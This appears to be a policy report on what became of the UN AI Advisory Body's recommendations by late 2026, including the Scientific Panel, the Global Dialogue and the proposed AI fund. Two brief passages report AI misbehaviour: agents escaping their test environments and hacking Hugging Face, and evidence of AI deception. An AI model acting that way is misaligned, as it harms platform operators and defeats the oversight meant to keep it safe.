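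In the Finnish Parliament's 2022 book, he and Ailisto gave three reasons why ever-larger neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, were a problem:

- Their results come from millions or billions of tiny effects, so people find it hard to explain what they do.
- They favour technology giants that have collected huge amounts of data, often at the expense of people's privacy.
- Training them takes so much computing power that it favours companies that can turn data into money, for example through targeted advertising, and the energy use was already becoming alarming.

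In its 2021 statement, FCAI also praised the European Commission for choosing a network of AI centres over one central site on the "CERN model", because each centre depends on local skills and businesses that cannot be moved. The Advisory Body's "distributed-CERN" is a similar idea on a global scale, though there is no evidence that Myllymäki suggested it.

The interviewer mentioned a Singaporean playbook as an example of how small countries can deal with AI. This is Digital FOSS's *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024). Digital FOSS is the digital branch of the Forum of Small States (FOSS), an informal group that Singapore helped to set up in New York in 1992 and that had 108 member countries by 2024. allAfrica reported that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority developed the playbook with Rwanda's technology ministry, and that the two countries launched it together during the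 Summit of the Future.

The playbook is a collection of members' best practices, not a set of rules. Its four chapters cover the building blocks for AI, AI development and use, trust, and international partnerships. *Introduction of AI Playbook for Small States*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists four difficulties for small states: funding, small home markets, access to data, and a shortage of experts. The more efficient AI that Myllymäki wanted would help with the data and some of the cost. It would not create more customers for a service in Finnish, and building such AI might require even more experts. Small countries may therefore have to pay for some of these services with public money or share the work with others.

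### Risks missing from the interview

Myllymäki does not discuss catastrophic risks, humans losing control of AI, autonomous weapons or whether the UN should one day have an agency for AI in FCAI's article. The interview is short and he may not have been asked about these subjects, so this does not mean that he thought them unimportant.

His closest published comment is in the 2022 chapter with Ailisto. They distinguished narrow AI, which does limited tasks, from strong AI, which would have something like human intelligence. They wrote that experts disagreed about when, if ever, anyone would build strong AI, but that a threatening kind was very unlikely to arise by accident. Their point has little bearing on the risk from companies that are trying to build such systems on purpose, or from people who misuse weaker ones.

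The chapter is also a poor guide to what he thinks now. He and Ailisto expected AI to remain narrow far into the future, and they did not think making neural networks larger would lead directly to more general AI. Since then, companies have built large models that can each write software, hold conversations and prove new mathematical theorems.

Myllymäki may have said more about these risks at conferences, such as Asia Tech x Singapore or the Public AI Congress on 11 February 2025, which listed him as a speaker from the ELLIS Institute Finland. Neither listing includes what he said.

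## Which recommendations have governments carried out?

By December 2026, governments had turned two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations into UN institutions, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. A capacity network had also started, though the General Assembly had not created it. The global fund was still a proposal, and the UN had a general digital office but no AI office.

### The recommendations in the Global Digital Compact

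UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The compact's text on AI appears in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. (The ITU, or International Telecommunication Union, is the UN agency for digital technology.)

| Recommendation | What governments agreed in the compact | Result |
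|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish one within the UN, on terms to be negotiated later | Adopted |
| Policy dialogue | To start one alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency | Adopted |
| Standards exchange | A call for standards organisations to work together | Weakened |
| Capacity development network | Support for training partnerships and existing UN programmes, but no network | Weakened |
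| Global fund | A request that the Secretary-General suggest voluntary ways to raise money | Deferred |
| AI data framework | Support for better data sets in developing countries, but no framework | Left out |
| AI office | A request for a proposal for an office to coordinate all the UN's digital work | Weakened |

The data framework is the least clear case. In a separate part of the compact, governments asked a UN commission to set up a working group on data governance, but the group covers data in general rather than AI training data.

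The compact included the Advisory Body's recommendations only for the panel and the dialogue, so FCAI's interviewer was too broad in writing that it included the body's recommendations. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) more safely states that governments took up "several" of them. Governments named the Advisory Body in the paragraph on the fund, the recommendation they put off.

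### The terms of resolution 79/325

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how the panel and the dialogue would work. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, by consensus. Its text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), is narrower than the Advisory Body's proposal in several ways:

- The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue cover only non-military AI.
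- The Panel's 40 members summarise existing research in one report a year, with shorter briefs if they see a need. The quarterly digests on the SDGs are gone.
- The annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts can describe a problem but not tell governments what to do about it.
- The Dialogue lasts up to two days and takes place once a year instead of twice.
- UN staff have to support both from existing resources, although governments, companies and foundations can make donations.

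The military exclusion is significant because the Advisory Body's members had been unusually direct about autonomous weapons. At a press conference in February 2026, a journalist asked Guterres about the use of AI in Gaza. He answered that he hoped the Panel would clarify which military technologies existed and how armies were using them (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). He seemed to overlook that the resolution doesn't allow the Panel to do this.

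The Advisory Body's members also wanted the panel to watch for threats serious enough to justify an international AI agency. The Panel's experts can still report such a threat, but they cannot recommend creating an agency. They also have no right to information from AI companies.

The resolution is stricter about conflicts of interest than the Advisory Body's terms were. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests when nominated, and members must continue to do so. No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN employees cannot serve.

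### The 40 members and the American objection

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats. Guterres said in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. After the review, he sent the General Assembly a list with one name for each seat.

The Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026, for terms that end in February 2029. The United States had asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN (2026), 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

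According to UNRIC, Finland's member, Anna Korhonen, directs Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence and works on language AI. She serves in a personal capacity, as Myllymäki did on the Advisory Body.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Andrei Neznamov, Russia's nominee. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39 members.

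The United States went much further in its objection. Newsday (2026) reported that Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel "a significant overreach" and argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and criticised the selection as "non-transparent".

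The complaint about selection is reasonable, since UN offices did the screening and member states saw only the result. The complaint about overreach is weaker, because the Panel can't regulate anything or even recommend a regulation. The United States had also let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote six months earlier, though it was clearly willing to vote alone. According to the UN, it cast the only vote that same day against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

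Americans have taken some part in the new institutions. Two sit on the Panel, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer. The White House sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Global Dialogue in July, where she spoke about AI adoption and economic growth (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

But the government's position did not soften. In September the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) contrasts this with China's opposite position and mentions a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents. The Advisory Body had wanted governments to report serious incidents through the dialogue it proposed,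 but the resolution does not provide for this.

China supports the UN's work but is also building its own organisation. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. This makes it harder for the UN to become the main place where governments deal with AI, even if the United States changes its position.

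### What the Scientific Panel reported

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that good policy depends on evidence, but that governments may miss their chance to act if they wait for conclusive proof. Bengio went a little further in the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), saying that there was growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI and that science could not currently guarantee that more capable systems would not cause catastrophic harm.

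The members organised their findings into seven areas, from the economy to human rights and child safety. Tanner and colleagues picked out several of them:

- The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent.
- The length or difficulty of the software tasks that AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind.
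- There are documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.
- The AI divide comes from a lack of influence over how AI develops, as well as from a lack of access to it.

The figures on computing power help explain why the American objection matters so much. If they are right, the United States, which most opposes a UN role, has three-quarters of the largest machines, and the 191 member states other than the United States and China share about a tenth.

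The co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the Panel's evidence, though the resolution had already ruled out prescriptive reports. As a result, a government that accepts the warning about safeguards gets no advice from the Panel on which ones to require.

The Panel has responded quickly to events. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel described the incident in a thematic brief in September. Tanner and colleagues wrote that briefs on the environment, child safety and which governance measures work were still to come. The next annual report is due in time for the Global Dialogue in May 2027.

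### Independence or political acceptance

Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that scientists need freedom from governments to be credible, but that governments tend to ignore findings they had no part in. The IPCC handles this by letting governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries. Each cycle takes six to seven years, which is far too long for AI.

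According to Oweke, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the Panel on administrative matters and a bigger role in nominating experts. Rich countries firmly opposed any channel that would let governments influence the Panel. Negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the Panel would set its own rules. In February, Britain's delegate asked the new members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

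There was much more agreement on keeping big technology companies at a distance, but Oweke pointed out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American ones. The disclosure rule makes these ties easier to see but doesn't remove them. Some conflict of interest is probably unavoidable, because a panel with no industry experts would know less about the most advanced systems.

Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Advisory Body, also criticized the preliminary report in an article she co-wrote for Tech Policy Press in July 2026. The article's title states that the report "does not establish its independence". Tanner and colleagues list the article among their sources.

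The Panel is designed more for speed and independence than for acceptance by governments. Because no government had to approve the preliminary report, the Panel could publish it in four months, but any government can also disown it. Governments go through the IPCC's summaries line by line before approving them, which is slow but makes the summaries harder for them to reject.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

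The UN launched the Global Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025 and held the first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The co-chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part in the Global Dialogue, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports fewer, with more than 3,000 participants and 163 countries, and over 60 ministers. Tanner and colleagues wrote that all 193 member states took part, which does not fit either count. Attendance was still far wider than at the G7 or the AI summits, and wide participation was one of the main things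 the Advisory Body had asked for.

Before the Dialogue, the organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. This is a serious disagreement about the Dialogue's purpose, and two days of speeches were unlikely to settle it.

The co-chairs published their summary in September. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

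1. AI has great promise but also wide-ranging effects, and countries need the capacity to develop it as well as access to it.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
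4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Few delegations would be likely to disagree with these sentences, none of which commits a government to anything. The co-chairs also acknowledged that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", which are most of what governments would need to agree on.

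The second session will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). It will be harder than the first because its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold negotiations between governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Those understandings would feed into a review of the compact in September 2027. The negotiations give the American worry about a drift towards global governance more basis than the Panel's work does, though a common understanding would not be law.

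Governments may also decide at the review whether to continue both institutions. The resolution describes the Dialogue as annual but sets dates only for 2026 and 2027.

### Human rights in the Geneva statements

Ayalew and colleagues compared delegations' statements in Geneva. The Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centred AI "grounded in international human rights law". The three scholars concluded that countries disagree on the need for a global approach to AI based on human rights.

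This is somewhat at odds with the co-chairs' third area of convergence. But omitting a subject from a short statement doesn't necessarily mean opposing it, and the bloc's members had joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, which lists human rights among the Dialogue's topics. The split is also not simply between rich and poor countries. Japan didn't mention human rights in its statement, while Uruguay, which had spoken for the Group of 77 and China at the vote in February, mentioned them in its own.

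The omission probably has more to do with priorities. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in 2025, the bloc's delegate stressed sovereignty, capacity-building and a real part in decisions about AI. Ayalew and colleagues thought the UN was most likely to produce actual commitments on access to technology and on helping countries govern it once they have it. Myllymäki emphasizes both inclusion and human rights, which delegations in Geneva did not always put together.

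### The network, the standards exchange, the data framework and the office

The capacity network has gone further than the compact's weak wording suggested. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026) traces it to the Advisory Body's recommendation and to an initiative by Saudi Arabia and Kenya. Zong's *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (2026) reports that it opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 as the Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, with nearly 30 centres and organisations in 19 countries. The signatories to its framework included institutions from Brazil, China, Germany, India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Senegal.

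Members are supposed to share computing power, data sets, models and training. HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute that Germany's foreign office nominated, described the network as being in an early phase, with members still working out its structures and rules. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai led much of the preparation, including plans for an interim secretariat, according to Zong's account on the university's own website. If China ends up providing most of the resources too, the network may look less neutral than the Advisory Body intended.

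The standards exchange and the AI data framework have made less progress. The ITU has set up an online database of AI standards, which partly fills the exchange's role as a register, but there is no sign of the wider forum that the Advisory Body proposed. There is also no sign of the data framework.

The UN has created an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI. It replaced the technology envoy's office, and the former envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, runs it. Oweke wrote that member states did not want this office to act as the Panel's secretariat, partly because UN agencies compete for mandates and money. They asked for staff from across the UN instead. Guterres announced in February that the digital office, the ITU and UNESCO would all supply staff, but that Gill would coordinate them. In practice, Gill has much of the role that the Advisory Body had planned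 for the head of an AI office.

### The fund that does not exist yet

In July 2025, Guterres delivered the financing options that governments had asked for. He proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI with initial commitments of $1 billion to $3 billion (UN, 2025). The fund would focus on countries with almost no AI capacity and aim to give them basic computing power, data, skills and a national strategy within two to four years. Over that period, this comes to between $250 million and $1.5 billion a year, close to the Advisory Body's estimate.

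He also suggested less common ways to raise the money. Large technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, donor countries could back bonds with long-term pledges, and creditors could cancel debt in exchange for spending on AI. One of his models was a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That is a weak precedent for a donation, because passengers have to pay the charge, while technology companies could refuse to donate.

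The UN's online tracker of the compact lists a milestone for the fund as completed, but the milestone was only to submit the report. Guterres asked for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that he was still calling for the fund's creation in Shanghai in July and promised recommendations soon. There is no sign that governments had created the fund or pledged money to it by early December.

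A smaller fund with a similar name, the Digital Cooperation Fund, does exist. The UN started it in 2023, before the Advisory Body had made any recommendations, and Finland is one of its donors. It had attracted $8.6 million in total commitments by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). This is about 2.5 per cent of the lowest yearly budget the Advisory Body had in mind for its global fund, and the money also has to cover digital public services, open-source software and other work. The fund's managers are now asking for donations to run the Scientific Panel and to pay for delegates from developing countries to attend the Global Dialogue.
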